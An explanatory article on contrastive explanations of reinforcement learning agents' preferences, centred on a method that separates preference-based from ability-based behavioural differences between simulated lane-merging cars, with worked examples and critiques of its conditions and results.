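# Contrastive explanations of what an agent prefers, drawn from behavioural differences

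## What a contrastive explanation of a preference is

A contrastive explanation of a preference describes what one agent favours by comparing that agent with an alternative, usually a second agent. An example is "agent A prefers to keep its distance from other cars, compared with agent B". Such explanations come from explainable reinforcement learning, a field that tries to help people understand the behaviour of software agents that have learned a task by trial and error. They help users choose between several competent agents, and help developers understand how a change in training affected an agent's behaviour.

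*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) simulates two self-driving cars. Each starts in the centre lane of a three-lane road and has to move into the right lane, which another vehicle occupies. One car slows down and merges behind that vehicle, and the other speeds up and merges in front. If both merge without a crash, the first may prefer safety and the second speed. But a car might also end up behind because it accelerates too late, or in front because it has not learned to avoid collisions and has so far been lucky. We therefore need a reason to attribute the difference to preferences rather than to one car driving worse.

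Gajcin and colleagues call a difference ability-based when one agent has trained to a higher standard and generally outperforms the other. They call it preference-based when both agents do the task competently but follow different strategies. This distinction is reasonable, but applying it requires deciding what counts as competent and what would show that a strategy comes from an inclination. Both decisions depend on quantities that reinforcement learning defines for every agent.

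### The merge as a decision process

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) writes as five components, (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states. In the merging simulation, a state is a list of ten numbers: the position (two coordinates), heading, speed and steering angle of the learning car, and the same five for the other vehicle. A is the set of actions. The learning car has five: speed up by 10%, slow down by 10%, turn the wheel three degrees left, turn it three degrees right, or change nothing. T, the transition function, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

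R is the reward function, the numerical score that the agent is trained to accumulate. A successful merge adds 1,000 points, a crash subtracts 1,000, and leaving the road subtracts 10. Gajcin and colleagues also scored five features of the driving: distance from the right lane, closeness to the other vehicle, change from the initial speed, change from the initial heading, and progress along the road. Each feature has an objective weight, a number that sets how much it counts. A designer can make one car more cautious than another by changing these weights.

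The last component, γ, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The agent's return from time t is

G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

With γ = 0.99, the 1,000 points for merging are worth about 818 if the merge is 20 steps ahead and about 669 if it is 40 steps ahead, so discounting gives even a cautious car some reason to merge sooner.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The state value V(s) is the total future reward it expects from state s. For an agent that takes its best action, V(s) is the highest Q-value in that state. Suppose that, when the other vehicle is level with the car, the cautious agent's Q-values (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) are 0.8 for slowing down and 0.6 for speeding up, while the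 faster agent's are 0.6 for slowing down and 0.8 for speeding up. Both agents then give the state the same value, 0.8, but choose different actions, which is roughly what one would hope to find if the difference were a matter of preference.

"Expects" is shorthand for a calculation. In Q-learning, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, the algorithm corrects its estimate after every step:

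Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the estimate based on this step and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. All the merging cars were trained with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Q-values therefore depend on the reward function and also on how long the agent trained and which situations it met.

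### Fact and foil

The idea that explanations compare what happened with an alternative comes from philosophy. Peter Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But any event has many causes, most of which nobody would offer as an explanation, such as the oxygen in a barn fire. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people narrow down these causes by asking, often implicitly, "why P rather than Q?" Lipton calls P, which happened, the fact, and Q, which did not, the foil.

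Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would account for either. Similarly, the 1,000 points for merging explain why the first car merged behind the other vehicle rather than staying in the centre lane, but not why it merged behind rather than in front, since it would earn the same points in both places.

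Lipton's Difference Condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A rival account by the philosopher David Lewis asked only for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to Lewis's account. Suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis, but only Smith developed paresis, a late consequence of the disease. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and could never have caused Jones's, so it passes Lewis's test, but it does not explain why Smith developed paresis and Jones did not. The same mistake is possible when comparing two trained cars. The penalty for crashing helped to make the first car cautious, and someone who inspected only that car might well identify the penalty as the reason it merges behind. If the second car trained under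 an identical penalty, the penalty cannot explain the difference between them.

For a contrast to inform, then, the two cases must have most of their history in common. Miller quotes Lipton's requirement of a "largely similar history, against which the differences stand out". Lipton likens this to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two instances that share every possible cause but one. The foil silently holds fixed whatever the two cases share, including things the questioner does not know about. This is also why a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one: nobody has to list every cause of the car's manoeuvre. (Philosophers have not settled whether all explanation works like this. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, reviews one camp that holds every scientific explanation to be contrastive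 and another that holds none to be.)

Lipton concedes that real cases seldom contain only one causal difference, and he leaves open how to explain cases with several. Trained agents usually differ in several ways. Two cars can differ in their rewards, the length of their training and the random events during it, and comparing only their driving doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

### Three foils for an agent's choice

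The nearest foil is another action by the same agent at the same moment, as in "Why slow down here rather than speed up?" *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer users' questions about reinforcement learning agents, treats this as the standard form of contrastive question in the field. Both actions share the same history up to that moment, so differences in history cannot explain the choice. The comparison is narrow, though, because an answer in terms of Q-values shows only that the agent rated slowing down more highly, not whether the rating reflects a penalty for closeness to other cars or a poor estimate of the gap ahead.

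The foil can also be a different policy. *TalkToAgent* lets a user ask what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the trained agent. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) formally defines such an explanation as a function of the state. The function returns the agent's action where it differs from that of a policy the user already knows, and "same as contrast" everywhere else. In the paper's maze experiment, the known policy was to move up in one half of the grid and down in the other, and to stay put if blocked, so users only had to learn the exceptions.

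When the other policy belongs to a second agent that drove differently, both of the behaviours being compared actually happened. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, calls questions about such pairs bi-factual ("why P but Q?") and distinguishes them from questions with an imagined foil. He knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed bi-factual questions.

A contrast between policies shows that two agents differ and where, but not that they have different objectives, or any objectives at all. Narayanan and colleagues built the policies in their experiment from randomly generated logical rules, without a reward function, and the contrastive explanations still reproduced the policies with at least 99% accuracy.

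One can investigate an agent's objective by contrasting the agent with what training would have produced under another reward function. For example, one can ask why this car merges behind when a car with a higher weight on progress merges in front. In Miller's terms, the altered weight is the counterfactual (the hypothetical absence of a cause), and the driving that results from it is the foil (the alternative outcome). This is close to the comparison Lipton thinks people want when they ask about Smith and Jones. They would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, and they use Jones as the available substitute. In a simulation, the two cars can be matched much more closely than Smith and Jones. Gajcin and colleagues set the first four objective weights to 5, 10, 20 and 50 for every car and varied only the fifth, for progress. This requires being able to set the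 reward and train again, which an outsider looking at a finished system usually cannot do.

These contrasts also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. Questions about a single alternative action are local, but questions about another policy can be either. For example, one may ask why two cars act differently at a particular moment, or how their driving differs over a thousand merges. Claims about preference are nearly always global, because one manoeuvre is weak evidence of an inclination. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that plays the same song in response to 10% of all requests. Each play is unobjectionable on its own, and only the frequency needs explaining.

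Little work seems to have gone into explaining agents' objectives directly. Rachum and colleagues pooled three earlier surveys and counted 192 papers that explain a policy, 105 that explain an action and 3 that try to explain what an agent is optimising.

### Three things called a preference

Gajcin and colleagues' method compared a safety-oriented car with a more aggressive one and generated the statement that the first "prefers states with" lower speed and a position less far along the road, among other features. "Prefers" can mean at least three things here. It can refer to the objective weights the designer set before training, or to the values the agent has learned, so that an agent prefers slowing down if its Q-value for slowing down is higher. It can also describe a pattern in behaviour, such as one car regularly ending up behind the other. Gajcin and colleagues use the word for the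 weights when they describe how they trained the cars, and for the pattern when they report the result. Between these two steps, they use learned values to filter out differences in ability.

The three senses often agree, and then the looseness does no harm. But they can differ, as several examples from the merging experiment show. Cars with progress weights of 0 and 1 had different objectives, yet both merged behind; a car merged in front only once the weight reached 2. (This is one simplified environment with very few cars, so the exact weight at which the strategy switches means little, but it is unsurprising that the weight can change over some range without changing the strategy.) Some other cars had the same weights as a near-optimal car but trained for 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, and they never learned a meaningful strategy. The designer had given them the same preferences as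 the near-optimal car, in the first sense, but their learned values did not reflect those preferences.

Gajcin and colleagues trained pairs of cars on the same reward for the same number of steps, but the two cars in each pair still chose different actions in some states. Over 1,000 episodes per pair, they disagreed in between 1,843 and 2,910 recorded states. The highest count came from two cars that both had a progress weight of 1. One of those cars disagreed with the baseline car, which had a weight of 0, in only 1,490 states. A raw count of disagreements would therefore have ranked two cars with the same objective as further apart than two cars with different objectives.

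An agent's learned values can change without changing its behaviour. If all its Q-values doubled, the best action in every state would stay the same and an observer could not tell, so Gajcin and colleagues rescale Q-values before comparing them across agents. Behaviour can also contain regularities that nobody wrote into the reward. Rachum and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that is rewarded for forward velocity and learns to keep its balance. Saying that it prefers to stay upright would correctly describe the pattern, but its reward has no term for being upright. Inferring the reward from the pattern is harder still, because different reward functions can produce the same policy.

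Whether an explanation counts as correct can depend on which sense of "preference" is meant. When Gajcin and colleagues compared the cars with progress weights of 0 and 1, their method found no preference-based differences, and they scored this as a success because the two cars drove the same way. Someone who wanted to know whether the designer had given the cars different objectives would have to score it as a failure.

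## Separating differences of preference from differences of ability

In December 2021, Gajcin and colleagues argued that earlier programs for comparing trained agents treated every difference in behaviour as a difference in skill. Their program finds situations in which two agents act differently, discards those that could come from one agent being worse at the task, and turns the rest into a sentence about what each agent prefers. The hardest part is deciding what to discard. If the program keeps differences caused by poor ability, it will describe a badly trained agent as a competent one with unusual preferences.

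### Collecting disagreements

The method needs both policies, both agents' Q-values, and a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Agent A acts in the simulator, and at every step the program works out what agent B would have done in the same position. A state in which the two policies choose different actions is a disagreement state. When A reaches one, the program does the following:

1. It lets A follow its own policy for k steps and records the state A reaches. This is A's outcome, o_A.
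2. It returns the simulator to the disagreement state.
3. It lets B follow its own policy for k steps and records B's outcome, o_B.
4. It returns to the disagreement state again and hands control back to A, which continues until the next disagreement or the end of the episode (one complete attempt at the task).

The program repeats this for n episodes.

Gajcin and colleagues adapted the procedure from *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022; already circulating in 2021), which used it to make video summaries of how two agents differ. The procedure's major advantage is that both branches start from the same state. The two cars have the same position and speed, and the other vehicle is in the same place, so the branches automatically share the "largely similar history" that Lipton required of a good contrast. Separate recordings of the two cars would not guarantee this, because the cars might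 never meet the same situation.

Recording the outcomes also corrects for disagreements that have little effect on them. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) gives the example of two agents that take opposite actions at every step, each alternating between an action and its reverse. Their states never move far apart, so their outcomes would be nearly identical.

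The choice of k matters for a similar reason. After one or two steps the cars have barely separated, and after a hundred both have probably merged into the right lane. Gajcin and colleagues used k = 10 and did not report trying other values.

Because A chooses the actions, the program finds only disagreements that occur along A's path. Amitai and Amir therefore ran the comparison again with the agents' roles reversed, and pointed out that where an agent goes is also evidence of its preferences. Gajcin and colleagues' published algorithm does not reverse the roles. If A is a cautious car that always drops back early, it never draws level with the other vehicle's front bumper, so the comparison will not show how the two agents differ there.

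### The conditions for a preference

A disagreement counts as preference-based if both agents are confident in the actions they chose, they value the disagreement state about equally, and, after k steps, A values its outcome about as highly as B values its own. These conditions are meant to capture cases where two competent agents see the same potential in a situation and both realise it, but firmly disagree about how to do so.

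Gajcin and colleagues measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns a list of Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each Q-value and divides the result by the total over all actions. An agent with one clearly superior action gives that action a share close to 1, and an agent that rates five actions equally gives each of them 0.2. The condition takes the largest share for each agent and averages the two:

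[max softmax(Q_A(s)) + max softmax(Q_B(s))] / 2 > α

The other two conditions compare state values:

|V_A(s) − V_B(s)| < β

|V_A(o_A) − V_B(o_B)| < γ

Here γ is a threshold, not the discount factor. Both conditions use state values calculated from Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gajcin and colleagues recommend an α between 0.8 and 1, and a β and γ no higher than 0.1.

An invented example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the two cars are level with the other vehicle, and A chooses to slow down while B chooses to speed up. Each agent's Q-values range from −1,000 to 1,000 over the whole task, so we rescale them by adding 1,000 and dividing the result by 2,000.

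| | Agent A | Agent B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the chosen action | 604 | 643 | |
| Q-value of each of the other four actions | 600 | 640 | |
| Confidence | 0.93 | 0.83 | average 0.88, above 0.8 |
| Value of the disagreement state | 0.80 | 0.82 | gap 0.02, below 0.1 |
| Value of the agent's own outcome | 0.85 | 0.88 | gap 0.03, below 0.1 |

This disagreement passes. Suppose instead that B speeds up but finds too little room in front of the other vehicle, and that B's value for its outcome is 0.70 rather than 0.88. The gap between the outcomes is then 0.15, and the program discards the disagreement on the grounds that B saw as much potential in the situation as A did but failed to realise it. The disagreement state and B's confidence in its action are the same in both cases.

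Not all the discarded disagreements show a difference of ability. When an agent rates several actions almost equally, its choice is nearly arbitrary. Gajcin and colleagues exclude such cases because they reveal no strong preference, but these cases don't show that either agent is worse at the task. The filter therefore separates disagreements that look like preferences from all other disagreements.

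### From outcomes to a sentence

The program then compares the outcomes of the disagreements that passed. For each feature of the state, such as speed, it collects the value in every o_A and the matching value in every o_B, and applies a paired t-test. This test calculates the difference within each pair and asks whether the average difference is large relative to its uncertainty:

t = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of pairs)

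Suppose four disagreements passed, and ten steps later A's speeds were 12, 13, 12 and 14 and B's were 18, 17, 19 and 18. The differences are −6, −4, −7 and −4. Their average is −5.25 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so t = −5.25 / 0.75 = −7. With four pairs, a t above about 3.2 or below about −3.2 is significant at the 5% level that Gajcin and colleagues used. The explanation therefore includes speed, and because A's average is lower, it describes A as preferring states with lower speed. A fixed template joins the significant features into one sentence. For features that are not continuous, Gajcin and colleagues suggest using a different test.

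Pairing is the right choice because the two outcomes in each pair come from the same starting point. But a statistically significant difference can be small. With 927 pairs, the most in any of the experiment's comparisons, an average difference of about 6% of a standard deviation is enough for significance. Gajcin and colleagues ran the test on several features and describe no correction for multiple tests. With five independent features and no real differences, at least one would be significant about 23% of the time.

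### The merging experiment

The only published trial of the method used the lane-merging task. The reward at each step weighted the five driving features, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as follows:

R = 5·(distance from the right lane) + 10·(closeness to the other vehicle) + 20·(change from the initial speed) + 50·(change from the initial heading) + p·(progress along the road)

As printed, the formula has no minus signs, so it would reward a car for staying away from the right lane and close to the other vehicle. The cars learned to merge, so every term except progress is presumably a penalty.

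The baseline, or safe car, had p = 0. For each value of p from 0 to 4, Gajcin and colleagues trained three cars on the same reward: two near-optimal cars, A and B, and a weak car trained for only 10,000 of the usual 100,000 steps. The filter should find preference-based disagreements between A and the safe car if they drive differently, but none between A and B or between A and the weak car. Each comparison ran for 1,000 episodes, with α = 0.8 and β = γ = 0.1.

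The table gives the number of preference-based disagreements out of all disagreements. Gajcin and colleagues also announce a comparison for p = 0 but do not report it.

| Progress weight p | A against the safe car | A against B (same reward) | A against the weak car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 1,490 | 0 of 2,910 | 0 of 2,691 |
| 2 | 182 of 2,779 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,001 |
| 3 | 216 of 2,464 | 0 of 1,843 | 0 of 2,006 |
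| 4 | 927 of 2,756 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 3,000 |

To check the first column, Gajcin and colleagues measured how each car A drove. Only the car with p = 1 drove like the safe car, merging behind and keeping its average speed below the starting speed. The filter therefore found preferences in exactly the comparisons where the strategies differed, and it discarded all 18,451 disagreements in the other two columns.

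However, the number of disagreements makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two of the comparisons between A and B produced exactly 2,000 disagreements in 1,000 episodes, one with the weak car produced exactly 3,000, and others produced 2,001 and 2,006. These totals suggest that many episodes were nearly identical, with the same two or three disagreements each time. The remaining totals are less regular, so something did vary between episodes, but the 927 preference-based disagreements at p = 4 might still be close to a single disagreement that recurred in most episodes. The t-test treats them as 927 independent observations and will overstate their significance to the extent that they are not independent.

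Counting pairs of cars is safer. The filter raised no false alarms in eight pairs, four with equal training and four with a weak car. Even if the eight pairs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They were not fully independent, because the same car A appears in two comparisons at each value of p.

The rise from 182 to 927 doesn't show that the filter measures how strong a preference is. The share of disagreements that passed was 7% at p = 2, 9% at p = 3 and 34% at p = 4, but all three cars followed the same broad strategy. The number that pass depends on how many satisfy three thresholds, and there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the weight on progress.

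### What the explanation offers a user

The program compared a safety-oriented car with a more aggressive one and produced the statement that the first "prefers states with x smaller, y smaller, h smaller, v smaller, u larger". Here x and y are the car's position across and along the road, h is its heading, v is its speed and u is its steering angle.

Part of this could help someone choosing between the two cars. The lower speed and the position further back both point to the more cautious car, and a developer could use them to check whether raising the progress weight had the intended effect. The heading and the steering angle are less clearly useful. Gajcin and colleagues ran no user study, so we don't know how readers would interpret the sentence. The sentence also pools every disagreement that passed, so it doesn't show when the cars differ. A passenger might care a lot whether one car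 is slower everywhere or only while merging.

A more serious difficulty is that the sentence mixes what the cars' rewards favour with side effects of how the cars drive. Assuming that x increases towards the right, "x smaller" means that the safe car prefers to be further from the right lane. But the task requires both cars to move to that lane, and every car in the experiment had the same weight of 5 on distance from it. The safe car was probably further left because, ten steps after the disagreement, it was still waiting for the other vehicle to pass. Every car also had the same weight of 20 on changes of speed. The explanation lists five preferences, although the designer changed only the weight for progress.

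Gajcin and colleagues ask which conditions an agent "prefers to end up in", and the sentence may be an accurate answer to that question. But the outcome is only a snapshot after ten steps, not a final state. A user who read the items as objectives would infer the wrong reward function, even in this case, where the filter worked correctly and the behaviour did come from a difference in reward.

### Weaknesses of the confidence condition

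Gajcin and colleagues did not test the three conditions separately, but putting invented numbers into the formulas reveals several weaknesses. The clearest concerns the units of the reward.

Suppose that an agent's best action leads by a Q-value of 0.3 and that the other four actions tie for second place. Since e to the power of 0.3 is about 1.35, the agent's confidence is 1.35 / (1.35 + 4) = 0.25, far below the threshold of 0.8. Now multiply every reward by ten. The agent can drive exactly as before, but the lead is now 3, and its confidence is 20.1 / (20.1 + 4) = 0.83. If the other agent's Q-values change in the same way, a disagreement that failed the condition now passes it, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. (Reward shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy, has the opposite pattern: it can leave the confidence unchanged and shift the state values.)

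Rescaling the Q-values before applying the softmax would remove this dependence, but then no agent could pass. Even the most decisive agent possible, with one action at 1 and four at 0, would have a confidence of only 2.72 / (2.72 + 4) = 0.40. Gajcin and colleagues mention rescaling only for the state values, and they did find disagreements that passed, so they must have used the raw Q-values for confidence.

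With rewards of 1,000 points, raw Q-values make the condition very easy to meet. At a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a merge from 20 steps ahead to 21 lowers its discounted value by about 8 points. If an agent expects any other action to cause just that one-step delay, its confidence is above 0.99. A lead of 2.8 points is enough to reach 0.8. A neural network that predicts values in the hundreds could easily be wrong by that much, in which case the condition would be met because of estimation error rather than a strong preference.

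The lead needed for a given confidence also depends on the number of actions. If all the other actions tie, a confidence of 0.8 needs a lead of about 1.4 with two actions, 2.8 with five and 4.3 with twenty. The recommended range for α therefore cannot carry over from one task to another, even if both tasks score success in the same way.

Averaging the two agents' confidence causes a separate problem. The condition is described as requiring both policies to be highly confident, but the formula lets a very confident agent make up for an unsure one. If A's confidence is 0.99 and B's is 0.62, the average is 0.805 and the disagreement passes. The program then reports that B prefers a different action, even though B may have been close to choosing the same one as A. An easy fix is to require each agent to exceed the threshold separately.

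### Weaknesses of the value conditions

Gajcin and colleagues rescale the state values but do not specify which states the rescaling covers. It cannot be done within each state separately, because the best action would then always score 1 and any two agents would give every state the same value. Amitai and Amir subtract an agent's lowest Q-value over all states and actions from each Q-value, then divide by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values.

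Even with this formula, the meaning of the thresholds depends on the range of Q-values. If an agent's Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000, a gap of 0.1 equals 200 points. The filter would then treat merging 20 steps ahead and merging 40 steps ahead as equally good, since they differ by about 150 points. But if someone measures the range only over states where the agent is doing well, with Q-values between 700 and 900, a gap of 0.1 equals 20 points, and the filter becomes ten times stricter.

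Rescaling each agent by its own range can also hide the differences of ability that the value conditions should catch. A weak car that predicts a crash or failure from every state might have Q-values that run from −1,000 to 0. A state worth −200 to this car has a rescaled value of 0.8, as does a state worth 600 to a strong car whose Q-values run from −1,000 to 1,000. The filter treats these values as equal, even though the weak car predicts that it will lose points and the strong car predicts that it will merge. In the experiment, the filter rejected every disagreement with a weak car, so this error is not inevitable, but nothing in the method rules it out.

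The requirement that both agents value the disagreement state equally can also remove real preferences. Suppose that one car's reward penalises closeness heavily and another's hardly at all. With the other vehicle alongside, the first car should value the state less than the second does, because it expects a larger penalty. If the values are 0.65 and 0.80, the program discards the disagreement, even if both cars drive excellently. Agents that want different things will often value a state differently, and the method treats this as a sign of unequal ability. The merging experiment could not reveal much of this problem, since the weight on closeness was 10 for every car and only the relatively small weight on progress varied.

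Another weakness of comparing outcomes is that each agent's outcome is scored with its own Q-values. An undertrained agent with inflated Q-values could drive into a bad position and still give it a value of 0.85. Q-learning is prone to inflated values because it repeatedly takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which is more likely to be an overestimate. Amitai and Amir noted that agents' estimates may be flawed, and they scored each outcome by adding both agents' values together so that the score didn't depend on one agent alone. Gajcin and Dusparic, who co-developed the 2021 method, later raised a similar concern in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They criticised methods that select important states for users, partly because Q-values can be inexact and are difficult to compare between agents. Their own filter depends on the same comparison.

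State values also leave out any reward the agent has already received. Suppose that B completes its merge on the tenth step and collects its 1,000 points, while A is one step from completing its own. A's outcome is worth about 990 points. B's episode is over, so the future reward from its outcome is zero. On the scale from −1,000 to 1,000, the rescaled values are 0.995 and 0.5, and the program discards the disagreement as though B had failed. Gajcin and colleagues call k the maximum length of a branch, which suggests that some branches did end early, but they do not explain how they valued an outcome at the end of an episode. (The network's own estimate would be unreliable there, because Q-learning never updates the values of a state in which the episode has ended.)

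### Whether each agent values its own outcome more

The method never checks whether A values its own outcome above B's, which is the most surprising omission for a method about preferences. Instead, it compares A's value for o_A with B's value for o_B, and these could be equal even if neither agent prefers one outcome to the other.

In the disagreement that passed the filter earlier, A valued its own outcome at 0.85 and B valued its own at 0.88. If A values B's outcome at 0.75 and B values A's at 0.78, each agent values its own outcome more highly, as one would expect from a difference of preference. If A instead values B's outcome at 0.95, A would apparently have been better off following B, and its decision to slow down looks more like a mistake. The filter passes the disagreement in both cases because it doesn't use the values that the agents assign to each other's outcomes.

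Computing them would be cheap, since the method already has both agents' Q-values and both outcomes. A fair check would also have to include the rewards along the way, because A might reasonably accept a slightly worse position after ten steps in order to avoid a risky manoeuvre. The quantity to compare is

(A's discounted reward over the k steps) + (discount factor)^k · V_A(outcome)

calculated once for A's own branch and once for B's, both times with A's reward function and A's unscaled Q-values. If A's Q-values are accurate and its policy is optimal, its own branch must score at least as high on average. If B's branch reliably scores higher, A has made an error by the standard of its own objective, which is close to what one would like "ability-based" to mean. This check does not require comparing the Q-values of different agents, although it does require knowing each agent's reward function,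 and it remains vulnerable to errors in the value of the final state.

Amitai and Amir's method tends to pick out differences of skill because it ranks a disagreement by adding both agents' values for each outcome and taking the difference between the totals. In the example where each agent favours its own outcome, the same four values give totals of 0.85 + 0.78 = 1.63 for A's outcome and 0.75 + 0.88 = 1.63 for B's. The difference is zero, so the method would rank this clear conflict of preferences last. It gives the highest ranks to disagreements in which both agents consider one outcome good and the other bad.

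### How to read the zeros

A filter that is too strict would also return zero for agents with the same reward and for agents of unequal ability. This filter does not reject every disagreement, since the same thresholds let through 1,325 between the safe car and the cars that merged in front. But it could still be too strict, and Gajcin and colleagues report only the final counts, not how many disagreements each condition removed.

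This matters because different conditions should produce different zeros. Cars A and B have the same reward and are both nearly optimal, so when they disagree, the two actions should be almost equally good, and the confidence condition should remove the disagreement. With the weak car, the comparison of values should remove most of the disagreements. If the confidence condition removed nearly all of them instead, the experiment would provide little evidence about whether the method can recognise a difference of ability. Recounting the disagreements with one condition switched off at a time would show which condition removed them, without training any new cars.

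The weak cars were also an easy test, because a user would hardly need a special method to recognise a car with no meaningful strategy. An agent that performs the task reasonably well but makes regular mistakes would be much harder to classify. And every weak car had the same reward as the car it was compared with, so no pair in the experiment differed in both reward and skill. Such pairs are probably common in practice, since two developers who choose different rewards are unlikely to train their agents equally well. The method classifies disagreements one at a time, so it could in principle attribute some of a pair's disagreements to preference and others to ability, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

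Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of the three thresholds and that their method compares only two policies. They hoped to learn the thresholds automatically and to extend the method to larger sets of agents. Learning the thresholds would presumably require disagreements already labelled as preference or ability, and such labels have no obvious source outside a simulation with known rewards.

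### Later comparisons of policies

The method has had few successors. Saulières covers work published up to 2024 and lists only two papers that compare policies, by Amitai and Amir and by Gajcin and colleagues, which is a slight undercount. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) compares a current policy with a proposed replacement. It finds the states where their behaviour diverges, groups them into interpretable regions, and describes how the expected outcomes differ. The regions show *where* the two policies differ, information that is missing from the sentence about the merging cars. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) compares more than two policies and flags pairs whose behaviour differs much more than their scores on the objectives would suggest.

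Dusparic, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since taken a different approach to explaining how agents trade off objectives. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) start with a single agent that takes a set of objective weights as input. They cut its recorded behaviour into short segments, group similar segments together, and train new copies of the agent on data from which one group is missing. They then measure how the total reward for each objective changes. If the totals fall for every objective, they suggest that poor training data may be the cause. If the total rises for one objective and falls for another, the missing behaviour probably played a part in the trade-off.

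This idea could help separate preference from ability, although Rajapakse and colleagues use it for something else. One could total each of the five reward features for each merging car over many episodes. A car that does worse than another on every feature is less able, whichever weights one applies. A car that does better on some and worse on others might be following different weights. The comparison uses rewards that the cars actually received, so overconfident Q-values cannot distort it. However, it can mistake incompetence for a preference for safety, because a car that never manages to merge can still keep an excellent distance from other traffic.

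No one appears to have tried the 2021 filter on a second task, but Amitai and Amir have already trained suitable agents. Three of them play Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. All three had the same default rewards and played reasonably well, but their average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Two differed only in how long they had trained, and the third had a reduced ability to see approaching cars. A filter that works should find no preference-based disagreements between any two of them. Amitai and Amir also trained three highway drivers for the same number of episodes on different rewards, including one for keeping its distance from nearby vehicles and another for driving fast in the rightmost lane. The filter should find preference-based disagreements among these drivers.

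## Contrasting actions, outcomes and reward components

Most other contrastive methods don't try to separate preference from ability. They compare what an agent does with some alternative, and the reader has to work out whether the contrast reflects the agent's objective. Saulières counted the methods that explain behaviour by its expected outcomes and found that 16 describe those outcomes as states and 10 as rewards. A comparison of states might show that one car ends up behind the other vehicle. A comparison of rewards might show that it went there to avoid a penalty for closeness, which is nearer to the agent's preference. However, comparing rewards in this way requires an agent that tracks each component of its reward separately.

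### A foil built from the user's question

A passenger in the cautious merging car might ask why it drops back before merging instead of speeding up to pass the other vehicle first. This foil covers several steps, so swapping a single action is not enough. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to turn such a question into a complete policy. The example agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. The user asks why it moves up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up.

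The foil policy acts on the sum of two sets of Q-values:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the values that the agent learned, and Q_I adds a bonus to the actions that the user named. If moving up has a learned value of 10 and moving right has a value of 7, a bonus above 3 makes the foil policy move right. The bonus shrinks as the agent gets further from the state that the user asked about, in proportion to

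w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

where d is the distance between the two states and σ sets how far the user's suggestion reaches. At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus remains, and at 2σ only 2% remains. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to the agent's own policy.

The program then simulates both policies from the same state, using a model of the environment that it may have to learn separately. It translates the simulated states and actions into concepts a user would recognise, such as "next to the monster" or "in the forest", and lists the consequences that occur under the agent's policy but not under the foil. For the merging car, the list would include "ends up behind the other vehicle" but not "reaches the right lane", which happens under both policies. Lipton's Difference Condition selects among causes in much the same way.

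The published formula for the bonus seems to contain a mistake. It makes the bonus proportional to the immediate reward of the user's action minus that of the agent's action. If the user's action earns less immediate reward, the bonus is negative and discourages the action it should encourage. Reversing the subtraction would fix this case, but the bonus would still be zero whenever the two actions earn the same immediate reward, as two steps across open ground do. The bonus has to outweigh the gap between the Q-values, as van der Waa and colleagues' description also requires.

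The method does not separate preference from ability. A car that drops back because it is cautious and one that drops back because it accelerates too late would produce the same list of consequences. The foil is also a problem because nobody trained it to perform well. If moving right leads into a trap, the explanation shows that the agent's route is better by almost any standard, but reveals little about what the agent favours. The contrast is informative about preference only if the user happens to suggest a reasonable alternative.

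The outcome labels also don't show what the agent prefers, because the designer marks each outcome as positive or negative. An agent that had learned to seek out the monster would still produce an explanation that lists the monster as a drawback. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) objects more broadly that these explanations "are not tied to the agent's internal preference computation". They describe simulated events, but the agent may have chosen its action because it predicted something else.

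### Videos of where two agents end up

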